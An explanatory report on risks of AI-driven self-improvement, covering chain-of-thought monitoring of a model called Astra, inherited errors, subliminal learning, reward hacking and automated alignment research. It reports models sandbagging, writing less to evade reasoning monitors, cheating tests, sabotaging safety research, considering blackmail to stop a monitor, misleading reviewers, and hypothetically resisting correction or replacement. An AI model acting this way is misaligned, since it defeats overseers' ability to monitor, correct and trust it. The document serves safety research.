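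OpenAI had instructed the models to sandbag and has no evidence that Astra does so on its own. Other forms of misconduct were much easier to detect. When Astra attacked a deliberately vulnerable system on OpenAI's instructions, a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. Astra also failed to hide long calculations from such a monitor, which suggests that it cannot yet do complex secret planning in writing. But when OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, without asking it to evade the monitor, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught fewer attacks.

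The cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass calculations through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain the greater control, which it found grew during reinforcement learning. The experts Fortune interviewed mainly worried that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

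METR published its evaluation of Sol on 26 June, and OpenAI released its successor, Astra, ten weeks later, on 3 September. A monitoring method that had caught nearly all of Sol's hidden sandbagging was close to useless against Astra's. OpenAI expects that if monitoring weakens by a similar amount in the next generations, it will soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. It has promised not to accept further losses beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is well aligned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also stresses the need for auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

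### Why interpretability lags

Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behavior, could provide a way to evaluate models that doesn't rely only on what they write. Even if a model controls what it writes, researchers can record its internal calculations.

One tool is the probe, a small program trained to distinguish a model's internal activity when it processes, say, honest statements from its activity when it processes deceptive ones. Researchers can then run the probe on new activity to look for signs of deception. A more ambitious tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the activity down into thousands or millions of recurring patterns, and researchers try to work out what each one represents.

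Researchers fit these tools to the internal activity of one model. The next model may represent deception with a different pattern, so researchers usually have to collect new recordings, retrain the tool and check that it still detects what they think it does. Their existing software and experience make this quicker the second time, but they may also need new methods if the company changes the model's architecture.

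Suppose a team needs six months to understand an important behaviour in one model. If a new model comes out every six months, the team finishes just as the next one appears. If a new model comes out every two months, its findings will be about a model three generations old. General lessons may still apply to the newest model, but the team would have to show that they do before anyone could rely on them in decisions about it.

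In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. That deadline is now close. OpenAI's September account of Astra lists monitoring internal activity among the alternatives to reading the chain of thought that the company is still investigating. Early this year, METR was exploring probes to detect models that reason about being tested. Neither organisation is responsible for Anthropic's goal, and Anthropic may be ahead of both. Still, OpenAI had a strong reason to use a reliable internal detector for sandbagging if one had been ready.

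### Whether AI can speed up testing

If AI makes research faster, it should also make testing faster, and in some ways it already has. People could not have checked the more than 54,000 tasks in OpenAI's simulation twice in a reasonable time. OpenAI also uses an automated attacker to find prompts that trick its models into following malicious instructions hidden in documents and web pages, and trains the models to resist them. Resistance rose from 96.2% for an earlier model to 99.8% for Astra. METR uses AI to flag runs in which a model may have cheated.

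In each of these cases, people had already decided what to look for. In its November update, METR tested whether models could decide this themselves by asking them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody can quickly check whether a new evaluation will reveal a danger that researchers have not yet thought of, so automatic grading is little help in training this skill. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

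As a rough illustration, suppose that three of an evaluation's eight weeks go to running tests and checking results, and the other five to designing tasks, timing people and weighing the evidence. If AI ran the tests and checked the results instantly, the evaluation would still take five weeks. If models were improving at twice the normal speed, they would gain 2.9 ECI points in that time, more than the 2.3 they gained in eight weeks at normal speed. At five times the normal speed, they would gain 7.2.

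Companies and testers could do much of the slow work before a model exists, by building long tasks and measuring how long people take to do them. This is probably the best practical answer to the shortage of evaluation time, and it requires money more than new science. But testers have to guess which abilities the next models will have, and faster progress uses up their stock of tasks sooner. For example, METR's larger task set from January needed a warning label by May.

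METR's result covers only public models at one point in time, and models' ability to design good evaluations could improve quickly, as their programming ability did. Even then, a company's best tester would often be the newest model or a closely related one, so the tester and the model being tested could share blind spots, as in AI code review.

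## Errors pass from one generation of models to the next

In a self-improvement loop, each model helps build its successor, so a flaw that testers miss can pass to the successor through any job the model does. If each new model started from scratch, the flaw would disappear along with the model that had it.

Errors can pass on this way at any speed, but faster development makes the problem worse because errors go through more generations each year and people have less time to remove them between generations.

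### Four routes into the successor

Errors pass most directly through training data. If a model has learned to sound more certain than it should and writes a million practice answers for its successor, the successor learns from a million overconfident examples. Developers can filter out wrong answers, but a correct answer can still sound too certain.

Flaws also travel through graders and tests. A model that scores its successor's answers will tend to reward habits it shares. If it writes the tests as well, it may leave out the cases it would have failed.

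Errors can pass through shared code even if the two models have nothing else in common. If the program that removes harmful documents from the training data has a fault, every model the company trains will learn from the wrong documents until somebody fixes the fault. Faults that human reviewers miss can last for several generations.

The last route is research choices. A model that runs experiments and recommends methods can steer its successor in a bad direction even if its code is correct. It might favour a training method that raises scores quickly and drop a slower experiment that would have shown the method makes models less honest. A bad research choice is harder to find and undo than bad data, a faulty grader or a programming error, because later work builds on it and there is no record of what the missing experiment would have shown.

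### A simple model of inherited error

Let e(n) be the amount of error in generation n. Suppose that a share *a* of this error survives into the next generation, and that building each model adds a fixed amount of new error, *b*. Then:

e(n+1) = a·e(n) + b

The total stops changing when people remove as much error in each generation as the new model adds, which happens at *e* = *b*/(1 − *a*). If *b* is 1, the total settles at 5 when *a* is 0.8 and at 20 when *a* is 0.95. If *a* is 1.1, the total grows without limit.

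| Share that survives (*a*) | Error after 4 generations | After 10 | After 20 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 3.7 | 8.0 | 12.8 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 4.6 | 15.9 | 57.3 | No limit |

In the first row, the company removes 20% of inherited error in each generation. In the second, it removes 5% and eventually has four times as much error. But after four generations the three totals are still fairly close, so a company with imprecise tests might not know which row it was in.

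If *a* is above 1, an error grows from one generation to the next. For example, an overconfident grader could reward answers that are even more confident than its own. A model that hides problems from testers could raise *a* for every other flaw, because people would correct fewer of them.

Speed affects the total error in two ways. First, a faster company builds more generations in the same time. If *a* is 0.95, a company that builds two generations a year has a total error of 8.0 after five years, and a company that builds four has 12.8.

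Speed can also raise *a*. Suppose a team can remove 20% of inherited error in six months. If the next model arrives after three months, the team removes only about 11%, so *a* rises from 0.8 to 0.89 and the long-run total rises from 5 to about 9.5. This assumes that each generation is still as large a step as before and adds as much new error. If the company has instead split one large step into two small ones, each adding half as much new error, the total settles at about 4.7, slightly below the original 5. AI could also help the team find and remove errors twice as fast, which would keep *a* at 0.8.

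The model treats all errors as one quantity, but each flaw has its own value of *a*. No leading company appears to have published such a value. Experiments on smaller models give some idea of how large it can be.

### Model collapse

The best-known example of errors building up across generations is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. They trained models on text generated by earlier models, and quality fell from one generation to the next. *When AI Builds Itself*, a blog post about drift in self-improving systems, explains why. A model mostly produces common words and typical cases, so any limited sample of its output misses some rare ones. The next model isn't trained on those, so its output is even narrower.

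In the post's simple simulation, each generation estimates the average and variance (a measure of spread) of a bell curve from 60 random samples, and the next generation draws its samples from that estimate. The estimated variance is on average 59/60 of the one before, because samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one. After 40 generations, about half of the variance is gone. The lost share follows the same equation as inherited error, with *a* = 59/60 and *b* = 1/60, so it approaches 1, where no variance is left.

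Real data prevents this outcome. If 6 of the 60 samples in every generation come from the original curve, the average loss levels off below 10%. The post similarly recommends keeping real data alongside generated text for language models, but warns that about 10% real data slows the collapse without fully preventing it, and that the mathematical guarantees require an accurate first model and a large share of clean data in every round.

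Model collapse is therefore a serious problem mainly for companies that stop using human data. It is also fairly easy to notice, because the models get worse at ordinary tasks. Training on human data is a less useful remedy where human examples are scarce. People have written plenty about history, but there may be few human records of the week-long programming projects that companies want AI agents to learn, and none of work beyond human ability.

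### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Other traits can pass from one model to the next without making it noticeably worse. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an example they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers, then trained a "student", another copy of the same model, on the rest. The student sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal.

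*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced most of this effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activity in that direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher produces. A student that learns to produce the same numbers learns a similar shift. When Blank and colleagues reversed this shift in the student, more than half of the new preference disappeared. Different models represent ideas in different ways, which would explain why Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights.

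Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA saves computation by training a small set of new weights added to a model and leaving the original ones unchanged. They found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of each conversation. In one set-up, a student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the instructions were the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left the instructions out.

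More recent experiments weaken this objection and show that a shared starting model is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect in a small model while training all its weights. They also trained thousands of students on number lists from teachers that resembled them to varying degrees. They then checked whether each student preferred its teacher's animal more strongly than every control student, which had learned from an unbiased teacher, did.

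| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and different data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The student becomes more likely to name the teacher's animal. Transfer between different models therefore does occur, but it is usually much weaker, at least when the student sees only the teacher's finished output.

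Companies can also train a student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word, which contain much more information than the teacher's text alone. Tang and colleagues found that, with this method, traits did not consistently pass on more easily when the teacher and student came from the same model. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Most of the detailed experiments used models with 160 million parameters, which are tiny by today's standards. The traits were harmless preferences for animals, trees and colours.

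A self-improvement loop makes this kind of transfer more likely, because successive models from one company are often similar. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that developers often start a student from weights derived from its teacher because this improves results.

The successor may not inherit exactly the same trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports experiments with 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours. In 678 of 900 tests, some other trait, often a closely related one, gained more than the teacher's own. A company that finds a flaw in one model and checks its successor only for that flaw could miss a similar one.

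### How much misalignment survives

Cloud and colleagues also found that misalignment can pass through filtered data. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of it does in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to give harmful responses on one type of task, such as medical advice. These teacher models gave misaligned answers to 83.3% of test questions on average, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The researchers then used each teacher to train a fresh copy of the original on harmless requests.

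The researchers tried three training methods. In the first, the student copied the teacher's answers after another AI model had removed any that looked misaligned. In the second, the student matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word in those filtered answers. In the third, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher only scored them word by word.

Subtracting the original model's 6.7% from both the teacher's rate and the student's gives a rough estimate of *a* for a single generation:

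| Training method | Student's misalignment after varied everyday requests | Estimated *a* | Student's misalignment after mathematics problems | Estimated *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's filtered answers | 57.6% | 0.66 | 25.6% | 0.25 |
| Writing answers that the teacher scores | 67.2% | 0.79 | 24.5% | 0.23 |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities | 71.5% | 0.85 | 31.8% | 0.33 |

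Every estimate is below 1, so without new errors the misalignment would fade. If the same share survived in each generation, about half of the misalignment would remain after four generations at 0.85, and almost none at 0.25. But each experiment covered only one step from teacher to student, so nobody knows whether the share would stay constant. The teachers were also far more misaligned than any model a company would knowingly use.

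The teacher's scores passed on misalignment even when the student wrote every answer itself. In a similar experiment with a larger model, Askin and colleagues removed the student's misaligned answers before they could affect its training, but this made no difference. They also trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities on correct mathematics answers that the teacher had not written, and the student still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. Checking the training text is not enough, because some of the flaw comes from the model that supervises the training.

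### How reward hacking spreads

A flaw can also turn into a worse one before it reaches the next model. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues showed this with reward hacking in 2025, when they trained a model on real programming tasks whose tests it could cheat. After it learned to cheat, it pretended to share its developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals, although none of this was part of the tasks. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations.

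The sabotage matters most in a self-improvement loop, where a model may be working on the tests and safeguards for its successor. If it weakens them, more of its flaws survive in the successor, including flaws unrelated to reward hacking. This is the most plausible way for *a* to rise above 1.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the basic result with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating, and hinted at how to do so. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then tested the models in other situations, including one where a model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would monitor it. Misalignment rose as the cheating began, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

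MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found a simple remedy, called inoculation prompting, which was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but it mostly did not develop the wider misalignment, perhaps because it no longer connected cheating with other bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny also found that the remedy worked, although they cite another replication that found no measurable benefit.

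Jose and Stastny then tried to instil the same belief before the training began. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model appeared to accept this. It described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged, and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

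A company that tested the model after training it on the documents, but before the next stage of training, would have concluded that the remedy had worked. It would have discovered the problem only by testing again after further training. This makes fast development more dangerous, because a correction that appears to work in one generation can fail in the next.

These experiments have limits. Jose and Stastny used only one model and four or five runs for each condition, and they made cheating unusually easy to learn. Other AI models judged most of the misbehaviour. Reward hacking is common in real models, as METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed, but it may not always lead to wider misalignment.

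### Drift and a check that the loop cannot change

Some systems modify themselves while they work, without waiting for a new generation. *When AI Builds Itself* describes a 2026 study called SAHOO, in which a model that repeatedly improved itself could get better at writing code while becoming less truthful. Most of the useful gains came in the first few cycles. After about five to eight cycles, further improvements came with a growing loss of alignment. The post also describes *Agent Drift*, a 2026 study in which groups of AI agents worked together over long periods and their behaviour moved away from what users wanted, even though nobody changed the underlying models. The post doesn't report the size of these experiments, so the number of cycles is weak evidence of how other systems will behave. But the pattern is what one would expect if a self-improvement loop optimises what is easy to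 measure.

SAHOO measures how far the system has moved from its original behaviour and stops the loop when it moves too far. This requires a check that the loop can't alter. If models could rewrite their own tests, one that had become less truthful might replace the truthfulness test with an easier one. Scores would then stay high while errors grew, and every later generation would face the weaker test.

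The choice of which earlier model to compare a new one with is just as important. Suppose a company lets each new model score up to two points lower than its predecessor on a safety test. Every model could pass this check while the score fell by 20 points over ten generations. If the company instead compared each new model with the original, no model that passed could score more than two points below the original.

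Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, built a loop with a check of this kind. In each round, their system attacks a model to find requests that make it behave unsafely, then tries different ways of training the model to resist them. A new version can replace the current model only if a fixed test shows that it is safer than the current model and remains close to the original model in following instructions and in willingness to answer harmless requests. If no version passes, the loop stops and keeps the last approved model. An AI agent proposes changes to the training, but separate software runs the tests and applies the rules.

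The researchers used ReSI on four models, and it approved one to three rounds of changes for each. All four loops ended because no new version could pass. An attack method not used in ReSI's training succeeded 86% of the time on average before the process and 31% afterwards.

The check protected only what it measured. After the process, Ministral, one of the four models, scored lower on two tests that were not part of the check. Its score fell from 71.2% to 66.2% on graduate-level science questions and from 73.4% to 70.1% on a broader test of knowledge. These were single comparisons, so chance may explain some of the loss, and the other three models' science scores did not fall. But a model's honesty could decline in the same way if a company left it out of its check.

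A fixed check becomes less reliable the more often a loop uses it. For example, the Claude agents that worked on the weak-to-strong problem inferred correct labels from their scores. Companies can reduce this problem by reporting only whether a model passed and by using some tests rarely.

People also have to update the check, because models soon master old tests. Errors can enter at this point if the newest model helps write the replacement. Before switching, the company could run both versions on the same models, so that a lower standard would show up as suddenly higher scores. People outside the loop should approve the change, and they need to understand the tests well enough to judge it.

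### Errors that do not hurt performance

Most inherited errors make models worse at their work, which is the best reason to expect these errors to disappear. A company compares each new model with the last one, and it won't release a model that writes worse code or fails more mathematics problems. Model collapse and ordinary bugs in training code usually lower scores, so developers have good reason to find and fix them quickly, especially when they face competition.

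This reply is right about most errors, but the rest can still build up. Suppose each generation adds one unit of new error. Of that unit, 90% hurts performance, and only 10% of this part survives into each later generation. The other 10% is hidden because it doesn't affect performance, and 95% of it survives. Over many generations, the errors that hurt performance level off at 1 unit and the hidden ones at 2. Hidden errors are only a tenth of new errors but two-thirds of the long-run total.

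Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, show that a small amount of training data can introduce a broad error into a reward model, a network that scores answers during training. They took a strong reward model that had always preferred sound advice to harmful advice in their tests, and trained it on 1,000 pairs of answers in which the harmful answer counted as the better one. All the pairs came from a single subject, either medicine or finance. The model then preferred harmful advice in 86% to 97% of cases across seven other subjects, including law, sport and home safety.

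On a standard test for reward models, the overall score of the tampered model, which preferred harmful advice, fell only from 83.8% to about 79%. That was still higher than the 77.9% of another good reward model that nobody had tampered with, so a company choosing between the two by overall score would have picked the tampered one. Checking the safety part of the test would have helped, since that score fell by 6.6 points after training on finance and 11 points after training on medicine.

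The effect was weaker for general questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. On these questions, the reward model preferred the harmful answer in 17% of cases after training on medicine and 37% after training on finance. The researchers reversed the labels on purpose, and a company's mistakes would probably be less consistent. Still, an AI system that labels training data in bulk could easily mislabel 1,000 examples by accident.

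Other errors appear too rarely to hurt performance. A model might behave badly only in long, unsupervised tasks, or only when it has access to money. If the tests leave out these situations, the flaw does not lower the model's scores. Flattery and overconfidence can even make a model more popular with users.

The most dangerous errors are those that raise a model's test scores. A model that cheats on tests looks more capable than one that doesn't, so a self-improvement loop that selects the highest-scoring model will tend to select one that cheats. Competition discourages companies from fixing this, because a company that removes the cheating may appear to fall behind. To notice the cheating, people have to check how the model got its score.

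### When an error becomes locked in

Lock-in is a state in which people can no longer correct an error in practice. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use the term for a society that freezes its current moral and political views before it has had time to improve them. The same could happen on a smaller scale to a flaw in a family of models. It would probably require four conditions:

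- **Nobody sees the flaw.** The tests don't cover it, or the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.
- **The flaw survives each generation.** The flawed model supplies the data, the grades or the code for its successor, and people remove little of the error in between.
- **No clean reference remains.** The company has no trustworthy older model, human data or independent test that could reveal the flaw or help to remove it.
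- **Going back costs too much.** Other systems depend on the newest model, rivals would overtake the company, or the staff no longer understand the system well enough to rebuild it.

If any of these is missing, the company still has a way to fix the problem. Clean references look especially useful. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher, the students' misalignment fell almost to the level of the original model. This worked with all three training methods, even though misaligned teachers had passed on only part of their misalignment. They suggest that the models' earlier safety training made the good behaviour easier to restore.

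This result is encouraging, but the teacher and student in these experiments were about equally capable. In a fast loop, the last model that people trust could be several generations behind the newest one, and the gap grows the longer a flaw stays hidden. A company would then have to use a weak teacher to correct a much stronger student. The weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues suggest that this would work only partly.

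The other option is to go back to an older model, which also becomes more expensive with time. If a company finds a flaw that entered four generations ago, it may have to rebuild all four models. It would also have to check every dataset, grader and program those models produced, because a new model could pick up the flaw again from any of them. A company can make this much easier by recording which model produced each part of its training system and storing older models and human data where its AI systems cannot change them. It has to do this before it knows about the flaw, because by then the records and clean data may no longer exist.

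## Capability research speeds up more than safety research

Safety research includes finding and removing inherited errors, testing AI systems, making them behave as intended and limiting the harm they can do. Capability research makes models better at tasks. If AI sped up both equally, each new model would get as much safety work as before. Some researchers expect AI to speed up capability research more, because AI helps most where success is easy to score, and success is easier to score in capability research.

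The position paper *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that this imbalance is one reason automated AI research is more dangerous than research by people. The argument depends on how much of each kind of research AI can take over, which nobody has measured well.

### Why safety is harder to score

A computer can grade a model's programming reliably, but a dishonest model that recognises an honesty test could score as well as an honest model. Lermen uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, as an example of a clear measure. The best models solved about 20% of the problems when it came out in 2024 and more than 85% by early 2026. Capability scores can also mislead. OpenAI later found that models had seen some of these problems in training. But customers soon notice when a model with a high score can't write working code, while a tendency to deceive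 people may become visible only after it has done harm.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that capability researchers have to show that a model can do something, while safety researchers have to show that nobody can make it do something. Average performance is also a poor guide to safety, because a single failure can matter more than many successes.

Showing that a failure is rare takes many tests. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August. A one-in-a-million failure would have occurred about 1,000 times among those decisions. AI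 can run millions of tests, but someone still has to make sure they resemble the situations where the failure would occur.

Some safety questions have no agreed answer to score against. Lermen asks how to define corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) and what a model should do when the people it answers to give conflicting instructions.

Capability research also requires difficult judgements. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. If AI can't choose good research directions, capability research will also be limited by how fast people can work, and the gap in speedup between the two fields will be smaller. The paper leaves open the possibility that AI could speed up AI development without these open-ended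 skills. Companies might make a lot of progress by optimising what they can already measure, whereas safety researchers would still have to judge what their measurements mean.

### How unequal automation adds up

Let *p* be the share of the work that AI automates and *k* the number of times faster that this share gets done. People do the rest at their old speed, so Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up:

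speed = 1/((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose AI does its share of the work ten times as fast as people in both fields, but can take over 90% of capability research and only 60% of safety research. Capability research then takes 0.19 of the original time (0.1 for people's share and 0.09 for AI's), so it goes 5.3 times as fast. Safety research takes 0.46 of the original time (0.4 plus 0.06), so it goes 2.2 times as fast.

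Each year's worth of capability progress now comes with about five months of safety work instead of twelve. The safety team's members may still feel that they are keeping up, because they are getting more than twice as much done as before.

| Speed of the automated share (*k*) | Capability research (*p* = 0.9) | Safety research (*p* = 0.6) | Safety work per year of capability work |
|---|---|---|---|
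| 2 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times | 9 months |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 2.2 times | 5 months |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 2.5 times | 3 months |
| Instant | 10 times | 2.5 times | 3 months |

Faster AI makes the imbalance worse, because the work that people still do limits safety research sooner than capability research. Automating more of the safety work helps much more than speeding up the part that AI already does. If AI could take over 80% of safety work and do it 10 times as fast (*k* = 10), safety research would go 3.6 times as fast. If AI could take over only 60%, safety research would go 2.5 times as fast even if AI did its part instantly.

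The values of *p* are invented, and 0.9 is well above what current evidence suggests for capability research. Even if AI had caused all the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic, *p* would be only about 0.56 with *k* = 10. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI raises productivity equally in safety teams and other teams. They recommend that companies survey both groups and test AI systems on both kinds of research task. Randomised trials would give better evidence but take much more effort.

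The formula also treats all work as equally useful. Some safety work carries over from one model to the next, and one good method that works on many later models could be worth more than years of routine testing. The ratio in the table shows how the balance of effort changes, but not whether a company does enough safety work, since it could start with more than it needs or far too little.

### Evidence that AI can do safety research

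The strongest evidence against the argument is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and two colleagues, August 2026). In the study, Claude agents worked on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reward hacking, and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training).

For each problem, four agents first surveyed earlier research. Five more then spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to train a small open model, testing them and reading each other's results. Each attempt could use one processor for about 30 minutes. The score combined three to five safety benchmarks and was zero unless the model improved on all of them. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could not see the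 test questions, and a separate AI monitor checked their code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model.

The agents improved the scores on all ten problems. According to Anthropic's summary, their best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. The top method for each problem also helped on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

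Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the problems. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

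This comparison gives the agents an advantage. The researchers never saw their results and could not improve their ideas, while the agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts. If scores vary by chance, the best of 150 will look better than it is. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20%, but Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human idea at only 20%. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining the methods that agents find.

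An experiment on a much more capable model is more relevant to self-improving AI. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet and had received little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data on it. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, raised the early version's score on an automated audit of all ten problems to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

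So a weaker model can quickly do useful safety work on a slightly stronger one. If results like this held for most safety research, *p* could be about as high there as in capability research, and the imbalance would mostly disappear.

### Why known failures are the easy case

People had already written benchmarks for all ten failures and published methods for reducing them, and most of the agents' methods came from that research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals used one published approach, which trains a model on its own answers that don't flatter the user. The study was originally titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Its later title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", describes the result better.

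Agents can try hundreds of ideas when each attempt takes half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for several days. If each test took three days, 150 attempts would take 90 days with five running at a time. With more chips, a company could run more at once, but the agents would have fewer chances to learn from one attempt before starting the next. Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to continue but improve more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training AI to predict which experiments will work, so that companies can save the long tests for the best ideas.

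When Chen and colleagues had agents work on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so fixing even a known failure requires several good ways to measure it. They did not check whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, an important gap because a correction that works at one stage of training can fail at the next.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight, they tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But a monitor found the cases largely because the agents wrote about their plans in their reasoning. Anthropic warns that catching cheating this way may not work with future models, and models' written reasoning has already become harder to monitor.

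### Handing alignment research to AI

Supporters of automating alignment research usually begin by citing a shortage of researchers. Wen and colleagues, who ran the weak-to-strong experiment with Claude agents, say there are far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. Lermen notes that in 2023 OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether the company's models can speed up alignment research as much as they speed up the building of their successors.

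Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes starting with empirical work, such as experiments on how models generalise from their training. Agents could use this work to improve the methods people need to judge harder research. Carlsmith separates the problem that people might be unable to evaluate the research from the problem that the AI might be scheming, meaning that it secretly works towards a hidden goal.

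*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper by researchers at AISI, argues that the evaluation problem could be disastrous even without scheming. It considers a chain of AI agents in which each one helps people estimate how likely its successor is to be safe. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys the successor, which then helps assess the next agent.

This chain could fail because individual studies contain mistakes that people don't notice, especially if the agents learned from human approval, or because people combine good studies badly. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each would miss a scheming model 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, all ten would miss it only about six times in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong in a way that makes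 every study miss a scheming model, all ten would miss it at least 10% of the time.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model share much more, including their training. The AISI researchers suggest asking an agent to capture the lessons of a large body of work in a few new experiments that replace it, so that people can check them closely. That would reduce the number of overlapping studies, though people would still have to judge whether those experiments were the right ones.

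In most sciences, later results correct such mistakes, but a company that wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe may not get a chance to fix its mistake. Lermen describes a model capable enough to resist correction and prevent its replacement, which would rule out the usual remedies of retraining it, going back to an older model or pausing development.

All these plans must start with an AI that is trustworthy enough. The AISI chain works only if the first agent is not scheming, because a scheming agent could sabotage the research on its successor. Lermen raises a similar problem. People need a reliable, aligned AI overseer to supervise automated research, but building one is itself a goal of alignment research.

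How much people need to trust an AI depends on how easily they can check its work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) distinguishes work that people can check easily from work that can be done before anyone can check it well. Mathematicians can use a proof from an AI they don't trust because they can verify the proof, but chemists synthesised thalidomide before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. In safety research, a company can let a somewhat untrustworthy agent propose training methods, then test them on benchmarks the agent can't see. It should be much more reluctant to let the agent choose the benchmarks, select which studies matter or write the overall safety assessment.

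Having people make the judgements that are hardest to check is probably the best way to start, but it keeps *p* low in safety research, which limits how fast that research can go. A company that hands those judgements to AI can go faster, but it may no longer be able to tell whether its safety research is any good. The most useful progress would therefore be better ways for people to check such judgements, even if they do little to speed up today's experiments.

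### Dangerous and protective capabilities

Unequal acceleration can also change which abilities arrive first. Chan and colleagues give an example in which automation would help. AI that predicts when and how attackers might use chemical or biological weapons could arrive before AI that helps make them, if forecasting is easier to automate. People would then have stronger defences at each level of danger. Their defences would be weaker if the dangerous ability were easier to automate.

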